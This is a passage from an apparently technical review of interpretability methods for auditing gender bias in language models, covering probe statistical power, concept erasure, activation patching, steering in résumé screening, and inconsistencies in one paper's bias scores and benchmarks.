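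At exactly this purity the audit would still miss the signal half the time, because the probe's score is as likely to fall below 0.555 as above it. To detect the signal 80 per cent of the time (a power of 80 per cent), the expected score has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher. The number of held-out texts is then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2}{3\left[\alpha(2-\alpha)/2\right]^2}$$

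| Purity | Best possible AUC | Held-out texts for 80% power | Total with cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.755 | 32 | 62 |
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 230 | 450 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 0.520 | 5,300 | 10,300 |

This explains the auditor's third result. With a hundred sentences, a guessing probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.058, so a score of 0.55 is less than one standard deviation above guessing. The best possible probe would also average almost exactly 0.55 if one sentence in twenty had a cue.

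Real probes need higher purity than these minimums. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the true separation, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity to reach the same detection rate.

The paper's abstract gives a shorter formula, in which the purity required falls steadily as separation rises. This formula is unsuitable for gender words because it assumes that more separation always makes texts easier to rank. Once the probe correctly ranks every text with a cue, more separation cannot help. With a separation of 10 and a purity of 0.05, the formula gives about 104 texts instead of 870. The paper does state later that the limit stops depending on separation above about 6, where all its template-based estimates lie.

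The last column of the table is for cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the texts into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. Every text contributes to the result, but each score depends on the labels of the other texts, so the AUC varies more than the formula for $\sigma_0$ predicts. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random numbers, the standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times $\sigma_0$, and a nominal 5 per cent test gave false positives in 7 to 11 per cent of cases.

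They therefore multiply $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which brought false positives down to between 2 and 4 per cent. With 300 texts, the larger $\sigma_0$ raises the purity limit from 0.056 to 0.080. The number of texts needed roughly doubles, since it grows with the square of the multiplier. An auditor who uses a single held-out set instead of cross-validation also needs more texts, to train the probe, so the doubling doesn't make cross-validation the worse choice.

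Testing many models adds another source of false positives. On pure noise, 83 to 95 per cent of sets of 24 uncorrected tests produced at least one false positive. Using the multiplier and a stricter threshold for each test reduced this to 3 per cent or less.

If an audit is below the limit and finds nothing, Hai and Li recommend reporting it as underpowered, because that result would be likely whether or not the model had gender information. The auditor should first count the texts with cues, work out the sample needed, and collect more texts if there are too few. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, also recommends reporting a null result with the smallest effect the method could have detected. Its own method had about 80 per cent power for effects of 1.5 on its scale, but too little for effects below about 1. *Toward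 Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) gives similar advice for comparing how well a classifier works for different groups of students, and suggests that low power may explain why some studies find bias and others do not.

The purity limit matters most for audits of natural text. It hardly affects Pearman and colleagues' probes, because nearly all of their questions mention gender. Those probes had small test sets and few biased answers, which are separate problems.

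### Nonlinear probes, layers and paraphrases

Under the assumptions of the purity law, a more powerful probe cannot help with a weak result, because the law limits every classifier, linear or not. In Hai and Li's 72 comparisons on real hidden states, linear probes found a signal in 69 cases, small neural networks in 53, and support vector machines with curved boundaries in 46. The support vector machines' typical AUC was 0.068 lower than the linear probes'. With 300 texts, the extra flexibility mostly fitted noise.

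The one theoretical exception is when the hidden states lie on a curved surface. A linear probe then measures the straight-line distance between the two groups, which is shorter than the distance along the surface. But in simulations with noise in every direction, even a detector given the exact shape of the surface scored only 0.934, against 0.933 for a linear probe.

Hai and Li tested every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On minimal pairs, the AUC was close to 1 at every layer. On mixed text, the last layer was never the best, and choosing the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. Some of this gain is due to chance, because the highest of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat the score of any layer chosen in advance. A researcher who scans the layers should use some texts to choose one and others to measure its score.

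In five of the eight combinations of model and bias, the best layer was the first or second. This makes sense for a probe that detects individual words, since early layers represent them most directly. The result may not apply to other kinds of text. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found gender easiest to extract at the last layer of their encoders, perhaps because their texts were whole biographies, with cues that later layers could combine. The result also doesn't apply to probes that predict a model's answers, which often worked better in deeper layers.

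To see whether the rigid templates had made the task too easy, Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their minimal pairs, and kept the 208 pairs that preserved the original cue. For gender, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 0.996, but the separation fell from 10.4 to 5.3 in GPT-2 Small, from 16.4 to 9.3 in GPT-2 Large, and from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the drop could come from estimating the separation on fewer sentences. Even so, separations measured on templates are probably about twice as large as those for more natural writing, and this difference barely shows in the near-perfect AUCs.

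### Job sentences without a gender word

All these experiments detect gender words, not bias. Hai and Li acknowledge that detecting them is evidence about a model's representations, not about harm.

Another test comes much closer to measuring a stereotype association. It uses neutral sentences such as "The person works as a nurse." Sixteen of the jobs in the dataset are also on the WinoBias list, which classes nine of them as male, including carpenter, mechanic and farmer, and seven as female, including nurse, receptionist and librarian. Combining these jobs with five sentence patterns and two neutral words ("person" and "individual") gives 160 sentences.

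Hai and Li had trained the probe to tell "man" from "woman" and similar pairs, and they applied it to these sentences without further training. The probe scored sentences about female-dominated jobs as more feminine, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87 depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest AUC, 0.873, which means that the probe ranks a random sentence about a female-dominated job as more feminine than a random sentence about a male-dominated job 87 per cent of the time. BERT-base was second, at 0.818.

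This result is more informative than the perfect scores because the probe's training data paired every job equally often with a male and a female word. The probe therefore couldn't have learned to associate nurses with women from that data. If it still places "The person works as a nurse" on the feminine side, the likely reason is that the model represents nurses as somewhat like women.

The main weakness is the sample of only sixteen jobs. Hai and Li report that the result is highly significant for every model (*p* below 0.00003), but their test treats all 160 sentences as independent. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the scores for each entity before running any test.

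With one score for each job, the standard deviation under random guessing would be about 0.15 instead of 0.046, and an AUC would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The scores for Qwen and BERT would be significant (*p* ≈ 0.006 and 0.02), but the lowest score, 0.688 for one of the GPT-2 models, would not. All six models score above chance, which is some reassurance, but their scores come from the same sixteen jobs, so an unusual selection of jobs would affect them all.

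A useful control would be to apply the probes for age, race and religion to the same sentences. Hai and Li trained such probes on the same contexts but do not report how well these probes separate the two groups of jobs. If the probe for "young" and "elderly" also reached 0.8, the result for gender would be less remarkable. On the other hand, the gender probe's score may be too low because of the labels. The list counts designers and accountants as female, although neither is a strong stereotype, so a sensible ranking of these jobs could have counted as an error.

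An and colleagues found a similar association by another method, with many more names and jobs. They computed a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and measured how far each hidden state lies along it. The idea goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), which placed job words on a line from "she" to "he" in older word vectors.

An and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two other models texts of the form "[Name] is a nurse. Is [Name] male or female?" and compared the hidden state of the name before and after the job. Across 28 occupations, the name shifted towards the gender that dominates the job, compared with a version that used "person" in place of the job. The shift was largest for ambiguous names. Together, the two studies make it likely that job words carry a gender association in models of this size, though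 sixteen jobs are too few to show how strong it is.

This association undermines the assumption that texts without gender words are uninformative. Hai and Li tested this by giving the neutral job sentences labels that matched the stereotype 75 per cent of the time, instead of half the time. As gender words became rare, the AUC levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 instead of falling towards 0.5. Many real collections, such as biographies, show a similar association, so counting gender words underestimates how much information the texts contain. The purity law then no longer sets an upper limit, and a score above the value it predicts might come from stereotypes, from accurate statistics about the people in the texts, or from both.

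Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, ran a comparable test on models that process images. They trained a probe on pictures of people whose gender was visible, then applied it to pictures of workers whose gender was hidden. The probe's results correlated moderately (0.52) with their main measure, which compares the model's representation of each part of an image with male and female words. By that measure, the models associated some jobs, including babysitting, with women. But when asked to guess the babysitter's gender, the four models answered "male" for 72 to 97 per cent of the images.

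## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

As Belinkov pointed out, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose the hidden state at "nurse" has a direction that records how feminine the job is. The model might use that direction to choose a pronoun but not to answer a question about who missed a bill payment. A probe that reads the direction would score equally well in both cases.

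To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. They can remove the information, replace it with information from another text, or push the hidden state towards one gender (steering).

### Projecting out a gender direction

The simplest way to remove information is a projection, which Jahan applied to the outputs of individual heads. For a single gender direction $w$ of length 1, the edited hidden state is

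$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

In this invented example, hidden states have only two entries and the gender direction is (0.8, 0.6):

| Text about | Hidden state | $w \cdot h$ | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| a female nurse | (7, −1) | 5 | (3, −4) |
| a male nurse | (−1, −7) | −5 | (3, −4) |
| a female carpenter | (1, 7) | 5 | (−3, 4) |
| a male carpenter | (−7, 1) | −5 | (−3, 4) |

The two nurses now have the same hidden state, and so do the two carpenters. Gender has gone, but the job is still there.

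In real models, gender usually shows up in many directions, so a single classifier's direction is rarely enough. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains the directions it does not respond to.
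3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

INLP can remove too much. Suppose three quarters of the nurses in the data are women and three quarters of the carpenters are men. After the projection in the table, a new classifier could still predict gender from the job with 75 per cent accuracy. INLP would then remove the job direction too, and with only two dimensions, nothing would be left.

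Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with a single formula. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when both groups have the same average vector. (The proof covers the losses that linear probes normally minimise in training.) Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

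$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors, and $W$ rescales them so they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with gender, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling before the formula subtracts that part.

In the unbalanced dataset of nurses and carpenters, the average is (5.5, 1) for women and (−5.5, −1) for men, and LEACE amounts to subtracting each gender's average. The female nurse moves to (1.5, −2) and the male nurse to (4.5, −6). Both genders now average (0, 0) across the whole dataset, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing about gender. But anyone who looks only at nurses can still tell the women from the men.

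*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this kind of leak and imposes its constraint separately within each group of the task, which here would be each job. It also warns that equal averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5. In this example, a linear score can still reach 0.56.

### What survives removal

The first warning that gender information can survive attempts to remove it came from word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* proposed removing the "she"-to-"he" direction from the vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words that originally leaned most strongly towards one gender and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them after the removal. It identified the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 88.9 per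 cent accuracy, compared with 98.3 per cent before the removal. Accuracy was 96.5 per cent for another method, which tried to confine gender to one entry of the vector during training. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

INLP removed more. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, though a small neural network still reached 85.0. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered linear accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten based on pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues later found, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), that one projection along the difference between the group averages worked about as well against linear classifiers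 as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other words less.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies, using a classifier that predicts each person's profession. They measured bias as the typical gap, within a profession, between how often the classifier was right for women and for men. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier could probably use gender differences that remained within professions, as in the example of the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had foreseen this problem and trained each INLP classifier on a single profession. Their gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

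Linear removal is weak evidence that a language model can no longer use gender, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to block nonlinear classifiers too. They train one network to turn each hidden state into a new vector that is statistically independent of gender, and another to rebuild the original from that vector and the gender label. If both networks succeed perfectly, no classifier can recover gender from the new vector, and nothing else is lost. Training does not guarantee this, and the proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for biographies, where gender correlates with profession. A researcher who uses any of these methods should therefore train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the edited hidden states.

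### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing the property and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this for grammatical properties in BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed each property with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

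| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
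| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe could find where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing random directions. The result for grammatical roles is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

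Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the effect of removing that property. They tested six properties, so they could have detected only a very strong correlation. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use.

Even that result depends on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When a mask hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for random removal. So BERT may rely slightly on phrase boundaries when it guesses a hidden word.

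The removal method also affects the result. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, they removed 17 dimensions instead of INLP's 360, and the largest effect moved from layer 6 to layer 11. When they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with a cruder method, while random removal left it at 0.69. The cruder method alone would have made parts of speech look far more important than they are.

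An amnesic test for gender bias would count stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers before and after removing the direction a probe finds. The choice of label is also crucial here, because a direction from Pearman and colleagues' probes may partly encode the chosen option, so removing it could change answers on any subject. It would be safer to learn the direction from separate texts, such as sentences about jobs that contain no gender word.

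### Patching between prompts

Activation patching extends the swap between two prompts, which Vig and colleagues used on attention heads, to other parts of the model's internal state. In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) used it on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts such as "The doctor said that". The models usually gave "he" a higher probability than "she" after stereotypically male jobs, and the reverse after stereotypically female ones.

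Prakash and Lee recorded the outputs of the feed-forward networks at the word "nanny" or "wrestler", then used them to replace the outputs at the job word in a prompt with the opposite stereotype. Replacing the outputs of layers 1 to 5 reversed which pronoun was more likely in 75 per cent of prompts for Llama-3 and 73 per cent for Mistral, but in a smaller share for Llama-2. In a small sample of longer continuations, the models mostly still wrote about the original job. For instance, after "The architect yelled that", Llama-3 with the replaced outputs continued with "she" and still wrote about the architect.

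This is fairly direct evidence that the models use a stereotype association, because neither prompt mentions anyone's gender. But all the patches came from two jobs, and the paper reports no patches between jobs with the same stereotype. If inserting "wrestler" into a prompt about a doctor also made "she" more likely, the reversals would be partly due to general disruption from patching.

Van Koevering and Field also found that replacing activations in early layers (0 to 7) changed the output most when they patched between prompts with women-associated and men-associated phrasing. Their probe had worked best at layer 5, within that range, which makes it more likely that the model uses what the probe found. However, the effect of the patches, like the probe's accuracy, may come from style rather than gender.

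### Directions taken from the weights

A probe learns its direction from labels, and the model may read a different one. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, instead calculate a direction from the model's own weights. They start with an output, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he". If a component multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and the vector $n$ picks out that difference in the scores, then

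$$n \cdot (Wx) = (W^\top n) \cdot x$$

The vector $W^\top n$ is the direction in the input that makes the component favour "she" over "he". Feed-forward networks are not linear, so the method approximates them with a linear function.

In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the direction derived from the weights accounted for 94.5 per cent of the variation in the pronoun scores. Linear regression did equally well, but needed 60 training prompts. On a task about politicians' parties, the weight-derived direction accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and regression for only 30 per cent. A probe can therefore find a direction as predictive as the one in the weights, but it may not if the training set is small.

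Dunefsky and Cohan also calculated a direction for occupations, from the scores for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus those for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". For one route through the model, this direction was almost parallel to the pronoun direction (a cosine of 0.966, where 1 means the same direction). GPT-Neo appears to use the same information about a name's gender to predict both a pronoun and an occupation. If so, the stereotype would lie in the weights that connect gender to occupations, and the hidden state at the name would contain only ordinary gender information.

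The method has two main limits. It ignores what determines where attention heads attend. And even when a direction correlates with an output, researchers still need to change the direction to test whether the output depends on it.

### Editing gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested removal on résumé screening. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the name and pronouns to indicate gender and race, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt was simple, these warnings almost eliminated bias, but it returned when the prompt described a real employer, such as Meta, and its culture.

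To find a gender direction, they averaged the hidden states for male and female versions of short invented scenarios and took the difference, scaled by how much each entry varies. They did the same for race. At every token and layer, they then moved the hidden state $v$ to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} (u_d \cdot v - b_d)\,u_d$$

The sum covers gender and race, $u_d$ is the direction for each, and $b_d$ is its midpoint. These are the average gender gaps over the four warnings, in percentage points, where a positive gap is in favour of women. The MMLU scores measure general ability.

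| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | After the edit | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

The edit cut Mistral's gap by about two thirds, with almost no loss on MMLU. It also cut the gap from 3.5 to 0.7 points for Mistral and from 3.3 to zero for Gemma-2 when the employer was changed to General Motors and the models were told to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The directions came from invented scenarios rather than résumés, so this is good evidence that they capture something the models use in very different texts.

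The averages hide how much the results vary. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one warning and men by 3.2 points with another. Before the edit, the largest gap in either direction was 3.6 points. The edit also changed how many people the models would interview. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while Mistral's fell from 40 to 33. Correcting the bias may explain some of this change, but not all of it, because Gemma-3 12B accepted more women and more men. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and report no comparison with random directions, so the effect of the gender direction alone is uncertain.

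The experiment suggests that the models use gender information in these decisions. It cannot show which gender association they rely on, because a model without gender information cannot treat women and men differently for any reason. The bias here favoured women, so it might come from a stereotype about applicants or from overreacting to the warning. Karvonen and Marks say they did not try to remove associations such as the one between nurses and caregiving.

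### When an edit gives the wrong impression

Steering usually adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state, but it can also cancel one. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that cancelling a direction this way is a special case of LEACE, for data whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The two methods therefore share some weaknesses.

Making hidden states more alike may not make outputs more alike. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, asked language models to recommend books, films and games to users who differed only in a sentence such as "The user is a woman". Steering reduced the difference between the paired hidden states by up to a factor of eight, yet the recommendations differed more than before in every condition they tested. Their output measure counts any change in the ranked list, so the larger differences don't necessarily mean the lists became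 more stereotyped.

An output can also remain prejudiced after losing its gendered words. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B to counter statements such as "Boys are careless" and reports the reply "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility." A test that looked only for gendered words would count this reply as a success.

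Large edits can push a model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Suppose hidden states average 8 along the gender direction for women and 12 for men. Moving a woman's hidden state to the midpoint changes its value by 2, but setting the value to zero changes it by 8, which puts it far outside either group's range. When Karvonen and Marks set the directions to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids large changes by blending the internal states from two prompts that differ in gender. It reports that the blended states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9984, which rules out a large change in direction, though a small change can still produce an unusual state.

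Removing gender information also disables legitimate uses of it, such as tracking pronouns or taking a patient's sex into account when a question about symptoms or drug doses depends on it. Dunefsky and Cohan expect simple edits that reduce occupational bias to damage pronoun prediction too, since GPT-Neo seems to use the same direction for both. Reports of reduced bias should therefore always include the model's accuracy on questions where gender matters.

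Finally, an edit may have no effect because the model has another route to the same information. The tokenizer splits "entrepreneur" into three pieces, and when Prakash and Lee patched only the last one, the pronouns often did not reverse. They did reverse when the researchers patched all three, using another job title that splits into three. Patching up to 100 of the most important heads, out of 1,024, reversed no pronouns. Patching every head in the layers containing those heads, about 15 layers in Llama-3, reversed the pronouns in 80 per cent of prompts. A researcher who stopped at 100 heads could have wrongly concluded that attention played no part.

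Removing gender information at one token is a weak test of whether the model uses it, because later layers can retrieve it again from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues address this by editing every layer in order, fitting each edit to the hidden states produced by the previous edits. If removal doesn't change the model's behavior, that is convincing evidence that the model doesn't use the information only if newly trained probes also fail to find it in the layers after the edit.

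### Evidence that a stereotype is in use

To show that a model uses a stereotype association, and not just gender information, the researcher needs prompts that leave gender open and edits based on jobs or traits. The following results together would make a strong case:

| Test | Result if the model uses the stereotype | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction learned from other jobs, in texts without gender words | Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers become more equal | The model does not use that direction, or has another route |
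| Remove random directions, with an equally large change to the hidden states | The imbalance stays about the same | The first result came from general damage |
| Replace the state at "nurse" with the one from "carpenter", then with the one from "receptionist" | "Carpenter" makes "he" more likely, and "receptionist" does not | The edit disrupts the model, or transfers something else |
| Ask questions where the text states the gender or the answer | Accuracy stays about the same | The edit also removed information that the model needs |

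The last row needs care because a model may use one direction for both pronouns and stereotypes, as GPT-Neo seems to. Removing that direction will then harm both, even though the stereotype is real. The replacement test is more informative in this case because it can show, without removing gender from the model, that a job changes the expected gender. Prakash and Lee's experiment already contains half of that test, and patching between jobs with the same stereotype would complete it.

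## Checking internal measurements against what models do

Stereotypes inside a model matter mainly if they affect what the model does, so researchers need to check internal measurements against a sound measure of behaviour. Pearman and colleagues depend on their behavioural measure more than most, because they used the model's answers to group attention scores and label hidden states. Their behavioural results contain inconsistencies that change what the internal results mean.

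### A bias score with two denominators

Their summary score is called Diff-Bias:

$$\text{Diff-Bias} = \frac{m_s - m_a}{M}$$

Here $m_s$ and $m_a$ are the numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers, and $M$ is the number of questions. Llama3-8B gave the stereotypical answer to 40.16 per cent of the ambiguous BBQ questions and the anti-stereotypical answer to 16.64 per cent. Its score is therefore (40.16 − 16.64)/100, or 0.235, as the paper reports.

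The paper gives Qwen2.5-32B a score of −1, which is the score of a model that picks the anti-stereotypical option every time. But this model abstained on 99.89 per cent of the questions, so the formula should give a score between about −0.001 and 0.001. The −1 makes sense only if the researchers divided by the number of biased answers. There were about three of these, and all must have been anti-stereotypical.

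The other Qwen scores have the same problem. StereoSet has only 255 questions, so the printed percentages and scores are enough to work out the number of answers of each type:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | "Unknown" | Difference ÷ all questions | Difference ÷ biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | no | 105 | 68 | 82 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-8B | yes | 101 | 51 | 103 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
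| Mistral-7B | no | 74 | 29 | 152 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 76 | 27 | 152 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 39 | 8 | 208 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 46 | 19 | 190 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 48 | 7 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 69 | 10 | 176 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| QwQ | no | 62 | 30 | 163 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| QwQ | yes | 78 | 14 | 163 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The paper's scores for Llama and Mistral match the results of dividing by the number of all questions, while those for the three Qwen models match the results of dividing by the number of biased answers. As a result, without chain-of-thought, Qwen2.5-7B appears over four times as biased as Llama3-8B (0.66 against 0.15), although it gave fewer than half as many stereotypical answers.

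Researchers can reasonably divide by either all questions or only the biased answers, as long as they use the same denominator throughout. The first measures how far stereotypical answers outnumber anti-stereotypical ones across all questions, and the second measures how one-sided the model is when it fails to abstain. The choice can change conclusions about chain-of-thought. With it, Qwen2.5-32B became more biased by the first measure (from 0.16 to 0.23) but stayed the same by the second. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed by the first measure and improved a lot by the second, though it gave so few biased answers that chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in seven. Reporting the number of stereotypical answers, anti-stereotypical answers and abstentions avoids the problem because readers can calculate both measures.

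The paper's main table and its appendix also disagree about how often the Qwen models abstained:

| Model and questions | Direct, main table | Direct, appendix | Chain-of-thought, main table | Chain-of-thought, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBQ | 98.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StereoSet | 81.6% | 53.3% | 74.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, BBQ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 81.2% |
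| Qwen2.5-32B, StereoSet | 78.4% | 78.8% | 69.0% | 60.8% |

In the main table, chain-of-thought barely changes Qwen2.5-7B's score on BBQ, but in the appendix it lowers the score by 40 points. The abstention rates reported with the probing results fit the main table. With chain-of-thought, they were 97.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on BBQ and 99.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The appendix figures probably come from a different run. If so, the average attention score for Qwen2.5-32B's anti-stereotypical answers may be based on seven questions instead of nine.

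### Faulty and familiar questions

Some of the questions are poor tests of bias. In the CrowS-Pairs items, the model has to answer "Which of these is more accurate?" about sentences such as "He addressed the shareholders as the CEO of the company" and the same sentence with "She". Neither sentence refers to a known event, so there is no basis for judging one more accurate than the other.

Other items contain grammatical errors. Pearman and colleagues found that models sometimes rejected an option because of its grammar, as with one in which someone "easily lifted Anse up over her head". The answer still counts as stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, so a probe trained on such answers may partly learn to detect bad grammar. Pearman and colleagues connect this problem with *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2021), an inventory of pitfalls in fairness benchmarks.

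The questions may also have been in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Pearman and colleagues suspect this for BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Their best evidence is for BBQ. When models reasoned about its ambiguous questions, they sometimes reproduced text from the disambiguated versions word for word, although that text was not in the prompt. With chain-of-thought, all five models also abstained more on BBQ than on any other dataset, and BBQ is the only one of the four originally written in this format.

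The evidence for the other two datasets is weaker. Explicitly biased statements and appeals to outside authority appeared only on SocioEconomicQA, which Pearman and colleagues describe as newer than any of the models' training data. They infer that the models had learned to behave well on familiar questions. But the questions in SocioEconomicQA are about money, debt and homelessness, on which a model can cite real or invented statistics, so the topic could explain the difference. Its source sentences also date from 2024, before QwQ's release. And if unfamiliar questions reduced abstention, all the models should have abstained least on SocioEconomicQA, but only Llama did. The other four abstained least on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, both from 2020.

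Contamination can also affect the internal measurements. A model that has memorised "unknown" as the answer to BBQ questions could have balanced attention scores, and hidden states from which its abstention is easy to read, without processing the genders at all. Newly written questions on the same topics would test this.

### Bias that multiple choice misses

Even a flawless multiple-choice test covers only one kind of behaviour, and it cannot detect the kind that Van Koevering and Field studied. Their prompts asked for emails and other documents and offered no stereotype to choose. GPT-4 wrote more formally in all three types of document when the request had men-associated phrasing. It was not simply imitating the prompts, since its replies did not differ in politeness even though the prompts with women-associated phrasing had at least seven times as many polite expressions. The complexity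 of a prompt also explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the complexity of the reply.

*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports on a study in which six models continued an open-ended story about a talking animal. Of the characters in 23,800 responses, 57 per cent were gender-neutral or had no gender, 41 per cent were male and 2 per cent female. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral wording to avoid bias in ambiguous cases.

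If neutral characters count as abstentions and male ones as the stereotypical choice, the models abstained more than half the time, and Diff-Bias would be 0.39 over all characters but 0.91 over those with a gender. The choice of denominator matters about as much for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It made 85 per cent of its characters neutral, 12 per cent male and about 3 per cent female, which gives scores of 0.09 over all characters and 0.60 over those with a gender. A high abstention rate can therefore hide how rare female characters are.

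### What chain-of-thought changed

Chain-of-thought prompting is a useful way to test the internal measurements because it changes a model's answers without changing its parameters. If the measurements track bias, they should change when the answers do.

In the main table, abstention rose in ten of the twenty combinations of model and dataset, fell in eight and stayed the same in two. The largest increases were on BBQ, from 43 to 76 per cent for Llama3-8B and from 64 to 95 per cent for Mistral-7B. The largest decrease was for QwQ on SocioEconomicQA, from 85 to 68 per cent.

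Pearman and colleagues report attention scores only for the Qwen models on StereoSet, so that is the one place where all the measurements can be compared:

| StereoSet, without → with chain-of-thought | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical answers | 39 → 46 | 48 → 69 | 62 → 78 |
| Anti-stereotypical answers | 8 → 19 | 7 → 10 | 30 → 14 |
| Size of attention scores | smaller | smaller | smaller |
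| Probe fidelity, average of four layers | 0.94 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.76 |

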